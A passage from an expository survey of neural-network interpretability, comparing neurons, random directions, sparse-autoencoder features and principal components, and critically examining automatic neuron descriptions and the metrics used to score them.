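The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because one looked at more of each direction's behaviour than the other. Suppose a direction is 0.8 times a dog unit plus 0.6 times a wheel unit. In a dataset, 1,000 photographs show dogs, another 1,000 show wheels, and none shows both. Each unit's activation is between 9 and 10 on its own subject and zero elsewhere, so the direction scores 7.2 to 8 on the dogs and 5.4 to 6 on the wheels. Its top 1,000 photographs all show dogs, yet half of the photographs that score above 5 show wheels. Someone who looked only at the top photographs would call it a dog direction and miss the mixture that scoring the whole dataset would reveal.

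Zhou and colleagues found that the best head detector among their rotated directions had top images that looked highly consistent, but it matched heads less well over the whole dataset. People can also misjudge ordinary units from coherent pictures. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) tested AlexNet with computer-generated images designed to activate single units, and found that units with recognisable images were not necessarily highly selective.

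Szegedy and coauthors were right that top examples alone don't separate units from random directions, but this doesn't show that the two are equally good detectors. In the BERT study, annotators found patterns in 80% of the lists of top examples for residual-stream coordinates and 82% of those for random directions, which doesn't show that they are equally good detectors either.

The number of detectors also depends on how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training. Accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell significantly. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its representations as it learns. Both versions of AlexNet apply a nonlinearity to each unit separately, so the nonlinearity alone can't guarantee readable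 units.

Random directions are also a weak baseline. In a layer with 12,288 neurons, like those in Qwen3-8B, a random direction gives each neuron a typical weight of about 0.009. A neuron with an activation of 5 contributes about 0.045 to the sum, along with small contributions from thousands of others. Outperforming such mixtures shows that neurons are better than a typical direction, but a well-chosen direction might be better still.

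### How a sparse autoencoder chooses directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network for finding such directions automatically. It is trained on another model's activations and usually has many more features than those activations have dimensions.

1. Run the model over a large amount of text and record the activation vector x at one point in the network for every token.
2. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes a list of feature values f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on from x. A ReLU or similar function makes many of them zero.
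3. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each value by a learned direction d and adds up the results to reconstruct x:

   reconstruction = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

4. Training adjusts both halves to reduce

   squared reconstruction error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The second term is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ leads to fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the feature values smaller. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature values for each token.

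The example with cats, cars and poems in two neurons shows why a penalty can lead to meaningful directions. A car produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder whose directions follow the neurons' axes needs two features to represent these activations, with values of 0.5 and 0.87, so the penalty is 1.37λ. An autoencoder with a direction for cars needs only one feature, with a value of 1, so the penalty is λ.

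The same penalty can produce a misleading feature. If cats and cars always appeared together, the activations would be (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. The penalty would be 2λ for separate cat and car features but only λ for a single "cats with cars" feature. The autoencoder would learn the combined feature even if the model used the two parts separately.

Researchers hoped that these features would separate what superposition had mixed in single neurons. An autoencoder can have as many features as its designers choose, and none has to line up with a neuron. In Anthropic's 2023 comparison, learned features scored far higher than neurons, which strengthened this hope. The method was still in use in 2026, when Neuronpedia listed autoencoders for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, along with a set of plain MLP neurons.

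### Asking people to recognise the pattern

Only one person rated the neurons and features in that comparison. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, recruited 481 people for three experiments on image classifiers, of whom 392 completed them successfully. The researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation instead of a sparse autoencoder. Both methods approximate activations as sums of learned directions, but non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers. The researchers chose it because ReLU activations are never negative and the results are more stable.

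For each of 80 neurons in a network, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. They kept whichever of the ten was most often the strongest. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all on neurons or all on learned directions. In each trial, nine images on the right strongly activated the neuron or direction, and nine on the left activated it weakly. The participant then chose which of two new images belonged with those on the right, so guessing would be correct half the time.

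| Network | Images on the left | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Any weakly activating images | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Similar subjects to the right | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Similar subjects to the right | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The researchers added the second experiment because the first allowed a shortcut. If all the images on the left showed monkeys, a participant could pick the new image without a monkey and never identify the pattern on the right. They therefore searched for weakly activating images with the same kinds of subject as those on the right. They say this only partly solved the problem.

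If participants either recognised a pattern or guessed, their 76.2% accuracy for neurons means they recognised 52% of the patterns, and their 85.1% accuracy for learned directions means they recognised 70%. This is a large improvement, although people still recognised about half of the neurons' patterns. The advantage of learned directions grew in deeper layers. Based on a gradient estimate, the learned directions affected ResNet50's decisions about as much as the neurons did, so the better scores did not come from choosing unimportant directions.

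The design also helped the learned directions. The researchers ranked images for a direction only among the 2,900 they had already chosen for the matching neuron, 2,500 of which activated that neuron strongly. The direction's top images therefore had to fit the direction and usually activated the neuron strongly too. A second filter like this would tend to make any set of images more alike. The neurons' images came from their top 150 out of 50,000, so the experiment tested neurons only at their strongest activations.

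Comparisons between networks also depended on the choice of unit. ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16 when participants saw learned directions, but there was no significant difference when they saw neurons.

### Principal components in AlexNet

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most. The second is the direction along which they vary most among those at right angles to the first, and so on. Principal component analysis needs no sparsity penalty and gives no more directions than there are neurons.

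Dey and colleagues showed people images from points spread along each neuron or principal component, rather than only the strongest examples. Each of 22 participants saw an ordered and a shuffled version of the sequence and chose the one that changed smoothly from left to right. On average, participants did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer. Because the sequences covered the whole range, this result is harder to attribute to the use of top examples.

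The way the images were chosen may favour components with large variance. For each point along a direction, the researchers picked the image whose activations across the whole layer were closest to that point. In a layer with thousands of neurons, moving along one neuron's axis has little effect on which image is closest, because differences in all the other neurons outweigh it. Moving along a component with large variance has a bigger effect, so its images are more likely to form a visible sequence.

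Dey and colleagues also measured how many directions it takes to account for 80% of the variance in AlexNet's first fully connected layer. It took 42 principal components or 2,782 neurons. Neurons could not have needed fewer, since no other 42 directions at right angles can account for more variance than the first 42 components. But the size of the gap shows that the layer's 4,096 neurons vary together in a small number of ways, which someone reading them individually would not see.

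Variance is a poor measure of importance, so the researchers also removed directions and checked the network's accuracy. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of highest-variance neurons. But the components carry more variance, so removing them also changes the activations more, and a larger drop in accuracy is unsurprising.

### Neurons as parts of circuits

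Both of these studies used older image networks, and the researchers mainly asked whether people could recognise a pattern. Arora and colleagues instead asked how many units it takes to account for a particular behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that produce the behaviour when the researchers set all the others to their average activations.

The behaviour was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers measured the difference between the two verbs' logits. They used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the units for each of four kinds of sentence, and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs.

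They scored each circuit in two ways. Suppose the difference is 4 in the full model and 0 when every unit is set to its average. If it is 3.8 with only the circuit working normally, the circuit's *faithfulness* is 3.8 / 4 = 0.95. If it is 0.2 with everything except the circuit working normally, its *completeness* score is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

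Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than learned features partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which has no preferred axes, instead of the neurons' activations. When Arora and colleagues used the activations, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

Neurons were still slightly behind autoencoder features because of the method used to choose units. The standard method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's contribution by moving its activation gradually between two values and adding up the effects. Arora and colleagues switched to a method called RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a number that is fixed for a given input, and needs only one backward pass through the network. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, and neurons were as good as autoencoder features. Further experiments on two Gemma 2 models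 supported the result.

The finding concerns the size of circuits, not how easily people can read them. Its main test also covers only one grammatical task and one family of autoencoders, which have eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. A better autoencoder might need fewer features. Neurons still have the advantage of being exact, whereas an autoencoder leaves a reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues let circuits include this error as an extra unit, although nobody can interpret it.

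Researchers asked the chat version of a large language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

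This is strong causal evidence about that neuron. It is weaker evidence of how readable the circuit is, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions and set aside the other 234. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

A neuron can be important to the output even if it is hard to interpret on its own. The exploratory forum post *do we need sparsity afterall* reports that neurons in Gemma-2-2B were active above a threshold on 10% to 25% of tokens, and that important ones could look polysemantic in isolation. Small sets of these important neurons still had large effects, but random sets of neurons did not.

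Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLP layers may help networks keep their activations sparse while handling more features. This could be one reason neurons did better in Llama than in AlexNet, but the studies also used different tests, so the comparison can't show whether gated layers made the difference.

### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Researchers usually judge and name learned features by the examples that activate them most, as they do with neurons. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* automates part of this by scoring each direction on how similar its top images are. A direction would score well if its top ten images were similar, even if the images below them were a mixture.

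Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested what high scores for learned features prove. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

| Version | Vectors for tokens | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
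| Randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random |
| Before training | Original random values | Original random values |
| Control | A new random vector at every occurrence | Trained |

The researchers made the two randomised versions by drawing new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The control tests whether the scoring method can give low scores. In the control, a word like "security" gets a different vector each time it appears, so even a good autoencoder has few consistent patterns to find.

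Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the residual stream had dimensions, and used 32 of them for each token. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, this meant 262,144 features in each layer studied. The researchers trained the autoencoders on 100 million tokens and picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. Llama-3.1-70B wrote a description of each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly. The researchers then gave it new passages with certain tokens marked, and it used the description to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

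In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained network and the randomised ones overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Trained networks had a clearer advantage in the smallest models, which fits an earlier result from Anthropic on one-layer models. Repeating some of the tests with a billion tokens, and others with different autoencoder settings, gave similar results.

This could happen because some features respond to a piece of text regardless of its meaning, which requires no training. One feature from an untrained network responded to "trainers" in passages about staff at a tennis club, simulators for practising tasks, and sports shoes. The description Llama generated for it covered people who train others, units of measurement, and abbreviations. Another feature, from a randomised network, responded to "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov".

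Random layers can preserve such features because the input is already sparse. Each position contains one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. If an activation is a sum of a few token directions, multiplying it by a random matrix changes those directions, but the result is still a sum of a few directions, one for each of the same tokens. An autoencoder with 262,144 features has more than enough to give each token its own. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy networks that random nonlinear layers can make activations sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

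The trained and random networks did differ in a way that the description scores did not reflect. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of three bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, and some features that responded to many tokens still had accurate descriptions. In the random networks, features that responded to many tokens tended to have poor descriptions.

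Heap and colleagues' result weakens a common argument for superposition, though they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing learned in trained models. The argument is that if an autoencoder's features are readable and neurons aren't, the model must be storing its concepts in overlapping directions. But the same contrast could appear in a random network, which has no concepts to store. Each neuron there has random input weights and would probably respond to a jumble of tokens, while an autoencoder could still find readable token features. This remains a prediction, because the study did not score MLP neurons in random networks.

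### Which faults go away with a better unit

Switching from neurons to learned features helps to separate faults in the neurons, which disappear after the switch, from faults in the way people inspect units, which remain.

Some neurons combine things that another direction can separate. Participants who saw learned directions from ResNet50 recognised more patterns than those who saw neurons, on the same task. Avrahamy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the weights of language models, where removing one part of a neuron left its response to other inputs intact. A network also has a fixed number of neurons, so a researcher can't choose a finer set. These limits affect some networks and tasks much more than others. For subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the correct point in the MLP layer and using a better attribution method removed the neurons' apparent disadvantage.

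Inspecting any direction, whether a neuron or a learned feature, can mislead when researchers choose vivid examples, read only the top of a list or rely on one text collection. An autoencoder can make the selection problem worse by providing more candidates to choose from. In Pythia-6.9B, each MLP layer has 16,384 neurons, while the autoencoders had 16 times as many features. Learned features also bring problems that neurons don't have, such as reconstruction error and features that split or merge depending on the autoencoder's training.

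A fairer comparison would show readers neurons, random directions and learned features in mixed order, with passages from the whole range of activation. It would take all three from both a trained model and a randomised copy. If neurons were more readable than random directions in the trained model but not in the copy, training must have made the neuron axes more readable. If learned features were equally readable in both, their readability would be weak evidence of what the trained model had learned.

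## Automatic descriptions of every neuron and how they are tested

Comparing neurons with random directions and learned features across a whole model would take more reading than any team of people could do. Since 2023, researchers have used language models for much of this reading. One model writes a description of each neuron in another model, and a score measures how well the description predicts when the neuron fires. Because every neuron gets a description, researchers don't have to choose which ones to study, but they still choose the passages that the describing model reads and the passages used for scoring.

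### How a model describes a neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI. They studied GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and used the much larger GPT-4 to do the reading. For each neuron, the method has four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL over a text collection and keep the passages that activate the neuron most.
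2. Show GPT-4 these passages, with the activation on each token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give GPT-4 the description and some test passages without the activations, and have it predict the activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. In this role, GPT-4 is the "simulator".
4. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the true activations.

If a is the true activation on a token and p is the prediction, the correlation is

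average of (a − average a) × (p − average p), divided by (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of p)

A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they are no help. Scale doesn't matter, so predictions that are all half the true values still score 1.

Correlation also ignores whether an activation affects what the model does next. For a stricter test, the researchers put the simulated activations into GPT-2 XL in place of the real ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula:

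ablation score = 1 − (change in output with simulated activations) / (change in output with the neuron fixed at its average)

If fixing the neuron at its average changes the model's predictions by 0.010 and using the simulated activations changes them by 0.004, the score is 0.6. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

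Most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample of passages may contain no strong activations. The researchers' "top-and-random" score therefore uses five passages that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones.

### A high score for a wrong description

Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on the word "Monday", 3 on the word "on" and zero on everything else. The passages that activate it most all contain "Monday", and the describing model describes the neuron as "days of the week". The simulator predicts 10 for every day of the week and zero for every other word. Suppose also that in ordinary text one word in 100 is "on", one in 5,000 is "Monday" and one in 1,250 is another day. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual activations for three choices of test passages, each 50 words long.

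| Test passages | Words | "Monday" | Other days | "on" | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 top | 250 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 5 top and 5 random | 500 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.96 |
| 200 random | 10,000 | 2 | 8 | 100 | 0.19 |

The description is wrong for eight in ten mentions of days in ordinary text, and it omits the neuron's response to "on". Adding five random passages hardly changes the score, because those 250 words have only about an 18% chance of including a day other than Monday. The large random sample shows both errors.

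### The first full set, for GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but most of the descriptions scored poorly. In layer 10, for example, the average top-and-random score was 0.147. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons weren't very interesting.

About 1.7% of the neurons, or some 5,200, counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Atkinson and Feucht report that a score of 0.718 would be higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons, so the cutoff for the 1.7% was probably a top-and-random score of about 0.7. At a correlation of 0.7, the predictions account for about half the variation in the activations.

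The 1.7% figure could underestimate how many neurons make sense to a person, because GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote. Scores rose when the researchers used a stronger describing model, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. The figure could also be too high, because a wrong description like "days of the week" can score above 0.9. OpenAI adds that a neuron may score low because it responds to many distinct concepts, or to one that people have no word for.

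Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models, which was discouraging for applying the method to the models people actually use. Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that were easier to describe. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the simulator's predictions, and repeated the process. The average score rose to 0.718, far above the 0.147 for that layer's neurons. This shows that layer 10 has directions that fit short descriptions well. But the procedure adjusted the directions to raise their scores and left the neurons unchanged, so the gap overstates how much easier directions are to describe in general.

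### An audit of the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons (0.6% of the total) whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they tested whether the neuron fires on everything that fits its description and on nothing else.

Huang and colleagues built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the neuron's description and put each one in a sentence. If the neuron didn't fire on a sentence, they counted a Type I error. For the second set, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the description. If the text didn't fit, they counted a Type II error. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

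One of the 300 neurons, described as "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, described as responding to four-digit years, fired on "1959" but not "2003", and also fired in a sentence about revamping a website.

On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the text that fit their descriptions (precision), and 50% of the text that made them fire fit the descriptions (recall). The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with random neurons. The descriptions therefore matched their neurons better than chance, but they were wrong too often to rely on. Among these 300 neurons, the original score did not predict which descriptions were more accurate, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1.

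The recall figure may somewhat understate how good the descriptions are. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 had written its descriptions from each neuron's strongest activations. A description that was right about the strong activations could still fail on many weak ones. The low threshold doesn't reduce the precision figure, because it makes it easier for a neuron to count as firing.

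Huang and colleagues explain how such descriptions could score above 0.8 with the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but this can affect the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%.

They also tested whether several neurons with similar descriptions would track a concept better than one. When they trained a classifier to combine the neurons' activations, F1 rose from 0.60 for one neuron to 0.73 for 16. But 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, so the descriptions helped only a little in finding neurons that carried the information.

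### Swapping a neuron's activation

The second part of the audit tested whether the model uses these neurons for the concepts in their descriptions. Suppose a neuron's description is "years". GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The researchers run this prompt again, but set the neuron's activation to the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to "2001".

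Huang and colleagues did this for groups of neurons with descriptions about numbers, verbs, times and locations. The tasks included converting units, putting verbs in the past tense and naming capitals. They ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped the activations of a growing share from the top of each ranking:

- by how well GPT-4's descriptions matched the concept
- by how much more strongly the neurons fired on the concept than on the other words in the test prompts
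- at random

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as random ones. Only the neurons for numbers had more effect than random ones, and they still had far less than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept produced 80% of the whole layer's effect. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

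This result is stronger evidence against the descriptions than against the neurons, because relatively small groups of neurons did have large effects, and choosing neurons by their descriptions failed to find them. The comparison is uneven, though, because the ranking by activation used the test prompts, which GPT-4 had never seen. The test also requires a neuron to determine the whole answer. A neuron that made "2001" slightly more likely would fail, even if its description was correct.

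Some descriptions were too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons contained the phrase "related to". Another description was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations than English. A program would give definite predictions, but it could be hard to write one for a neuron that responds to something like sarcasm.

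### Descriptions for Llama-3.1-8B

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research lab Transluce, describes all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These neurons are gated, so their activations can be positive or negative, and the paper describes the two separately. The passages used to produce the descriptions came from a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text.

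The main improvement was to write many descriptions and keep the best. For each pole, a version of GPT-4o-mini trained for this task wrote 25 descriptions based on 10 to 20 top passages. A simulator based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then scored each description on 20 new passages that strongly activated the neuron and five new random passages.

Choi and colleagues show five descriptions of one neuron in the last layer. One description, "specific terms related to technical information", scored 0.01. Another, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and the Russian "НАБ", scored 0.86. The passages that activated the neuron most came from legal notices, software reports and an Italian text about black holes, so a reader looking for a shared topic would have found none. The describing model could easily have missed the pattern too if it had made only one attempt.

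One of the researchers described 100 randomly chosen neurons, one pole each, to compare a person's descriptions with the automatic ones. The researcher had the same passages and could revise each description after seeing its score. On a further set of passages, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the researcher's scored 0.55. The automatic description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

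The simulator had been trained on automatic descriptions, which could have favored them. When a larger Llama model without this training was the simulator, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the automatic descriptions scored higher for 65 neurons. The result therefore holds with a different simulator, but the size of the scores depends heavily on which simulator is used. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, object to this kind of scoring because a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at finding patterns more than the quality of the description.

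For the same reason, the rise in scores since GPT-2 XL doesn't show that neurons in newer models are easier to interpret. Choi and colleagues changed the model, the describer and the simulator, and strongly activating passages made up 80% of their test set, compared with half for Bills and colleagues. They warn that their descriptions don't represent a neuron's behaviour across its whole range. While using them, they also found neurons with descriptions about the Bible that were active on unrelated text.

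### Three tests on a 2026 model

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before describing them. They then tested the descriptions in three main ways.

In the detection test, a judge model read a description and a passage and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages that activated the neuron.

Random text is an easy contrast because it rarely contains anything close to what the neuron responds to. In the "Monday" neuron example, a judge who relies on the description "days of the week" might see 100 passages that contain "Monday" and 100 random ones. The judge gets all of the first hundred right. About 4% of the random passages contain another day, so the judge is right about 98% of the time overall. If every passage in the second hundred contained "Tuesday" or "Friday" instead, the judge would be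 right only 50% of the time. EleutherAI, a research group that develops similar tests for learned features, also calls random counterexamples a weak signal for precision.

An accuracy of 95% can also overstate how reliable the judge's predictions of firing are when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage out of 100, and the judge makes mistakes on 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. In 10,000 passages, the judge detects 95 of the 100 firings but raises 495 false alarms, so its predictions that the neuron will fire are right about one time in six.

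In the simulation test, a model used the neuron's description to predict its activation on each token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions removed 73% of the reversible damage from ablating the neuron. For example, if ablation raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10 and at most 0.08 of that increase can be reversed, removing 73% of that 0.08 would bring the loss down to about 2.04.

This is the most demanding of the three tests because it gives more weight to errors that affect the model's predictions. It is similar to the 2023 ablation score, but the two aren't directly comparable. The 73% applies only when the neuron is strongly active. And since the simulated activation still goes through the neuron's real output vector, a description can score well if it predicts when and how strongly the neuron fires, even if it doesn't mention what the neuron does to the output.

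In one test, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This shows that a description names something the neuron responds to, but not that it is complete, because a writer given the label "snow" would never try dogs, even if the neuron also responded to them.

These results are much more encouraging than the audit of GPT-2 XL. They are good evidence that short descriptions can capture the strong activations of neurons in a current model, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are neither too broad nor too narrow. Huang and colleagues tested this by trying other text that fit each description. Repeating their audit on the new descriptions, with "Thursday" as well as "Wednesday", would show how much has improved.

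### Checking the scores themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 ways of scoring a description of a neuron. Its first example uses a neuron that fires on pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The overlap score is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

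| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The labels "pet" and "animal" get the same recall for this neuron, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" all get the same precision, so only the overlap score singles out "pet" as the correct description. Perhaps the most common test is to ask people whether a neuron's top examples fit its label. This measures only recall, so "animal" and even "thing" would pass as perfect labels for this neuron.

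Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two checks. Both start with a correct description and a record of which inputs fit it:

- Missing labels: randomly remove half of the inputs from the record, as if the description were too narrow.
- Extra labels: add random inputs until the record is twice as long, as if the description were too broad.

Either change makes the description worse, so a reliable score should fall. The researchers tested this on neurons and other units from image and language models. The table shows how often six of the scores fell noticeably.

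| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, random sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |

Only five of the 18 scores clearly passed both checks: correlation, F1, the overlap score, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Correlation passed on a random sample but failed on a top-and-random sample, the kind Bills and colleagues and Choi and colleagues used it with.

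Most of the failures occur because many neurons fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on ten of 10,000 inputs, and a description fits those ten and ten others. The ten extra inputs lower plain accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%, because the description is still right about the 9,980 inputs that neither fit it nor activate the neuron. But F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, and the overlap score falls from 1 to 0.5.

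These results also apply to two of the tests by Tigges and colleagues. If detection uses equal numbers of firing and random passages, its accuracy behaves like balanced accuracy, which often misses that a description is too broad. Tests that have a model write fitting text, as PRISM's does, favour descriptions that are too narrow, because the written examples cover only some of what fits a description. Using both kinds of test covers more errors than using either alone, but a description could still be too broad in one respect and too narrow in another.

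In a second comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose function they already knew, such as the final units of an image classifier, each of which stands for one category. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary correlation did best, at 0.88, and the top-and-random version reached only 0.66. But training ties final units directly to their categories, so the ranking of the scores could differ for hidden neurons with messier behaviour.

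The researchers stress that a score must pass both checks, but that passing them is not sufficient. For example, a score can pass both and still be high for a network that has learned nothing, as description scores were for features from randomised transformers.

### What RACE estimates

RACE, a method by Wang and colleagues, ranks neurons by how consistently they contribute in one subject area, without using descriptions. It lowers each neuron's score to account for uncertainty, by default enough that the neuron's true average contribution should exceed the score with 95% probability. This assumes that the contributions follow a bell curve and that each token is an independent observation. Tokens from the same answer resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

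A high RACE score means that the neuron reliably takes part in what its layer does on a type of task, such as programming problems. The score doesn't show what the neuron tracks, which could be brackets, variable names or the end of a function. Automatic descriptions are meant to identify that, so a researcher could use RACE to find neurons that matter for a task and then have a model describe them.

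Wang and colleagues tested the ranking by setting the activations of top-ranked neurons to zero. In Qwen3-4B, they chose five MLP neurons per layer using MBPP+, a set of programming problems. Zeroing their activations reduced accuracy on those problems from 82.3% to 74.3%, but reduced accuracy on a mathematics test only from 94.4% to 92.8%. Accuracy on HumanEval+, a second set of programming problems, fell from 83.5% to zero.

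Oddly, the model's score dropped only a little on the set the researchers had used to choose the neurons but fell to zero on the second set. A specific fault, such as giving answers in the wrong format, could explain this better than a general loss of programming ability. Ranking the neurons by their plain average, without the penalty for uncertainty, gave nearly the same results (75.1% and zero).

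Wang and colleagues ran a narrower, more convincing test. They looked for neurons involved in Python comprehensions, a compact way of building lists that programmers can always replace with a loop. They set ten neurons per layer to zero, excluding any that also ranked highly on general text. The number of MBPP+ answers that contained a comprehension fell from 55 to 16, and most of the 16 still worked. The neurons clearly influence whether the model uses comprehensions, but the test doesn't show what any single neuron contributes.

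RACE also takes little computation. In one measurement, it added 0.63 times the computation of a normal model run, compared with about 144 times for two gradient-based methods.

### Reading by hand and by machine

Automatic reading covers far more neurons than a person can, at far lower cost. In the comparison by Choi and colleagues, the person took about 3.6 minutes to describe one pole of a neuron. At that speed, describing both poles of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 27 years of full-time work. The automatic descriptions cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron, including the scoring. Learned features can be much more numerous than neurons, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that the largest Llama models could have hundreds of millions or even billions of them.

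Having people check every description for Llama-3.1-8B would cost about $2 million, nearly 100 times as much as writing them. This estimate uses the budget of about $2.20 per description in the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Checking a random sample of 1,000 would cost about $2,200 and would be enough to estimate how often the descriptions are wrong. *Beyond Top Activations* criticises existing human ratings as noisy, costly and usually limited to the inputs that activate a unit most. Its own study used three raters and 180 inputs for each unit.

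Describing every neuron removes the selection bias of a hand-picked gallery, but that bias can return if people sort the descriptions by score and read only the best ones. Automatic description also adds its own bias. Feldhus and Kopf ask whether language models tend to write simple descriptions, such as "names of cities", and miss more abstract patterns, such as agreement between subject and verb. If one model describes every neuron, it may make the same kind of mistake hundreds of thousands of times. People make mistakes too, but several readers are less likely to all miss the same kind of pattern.

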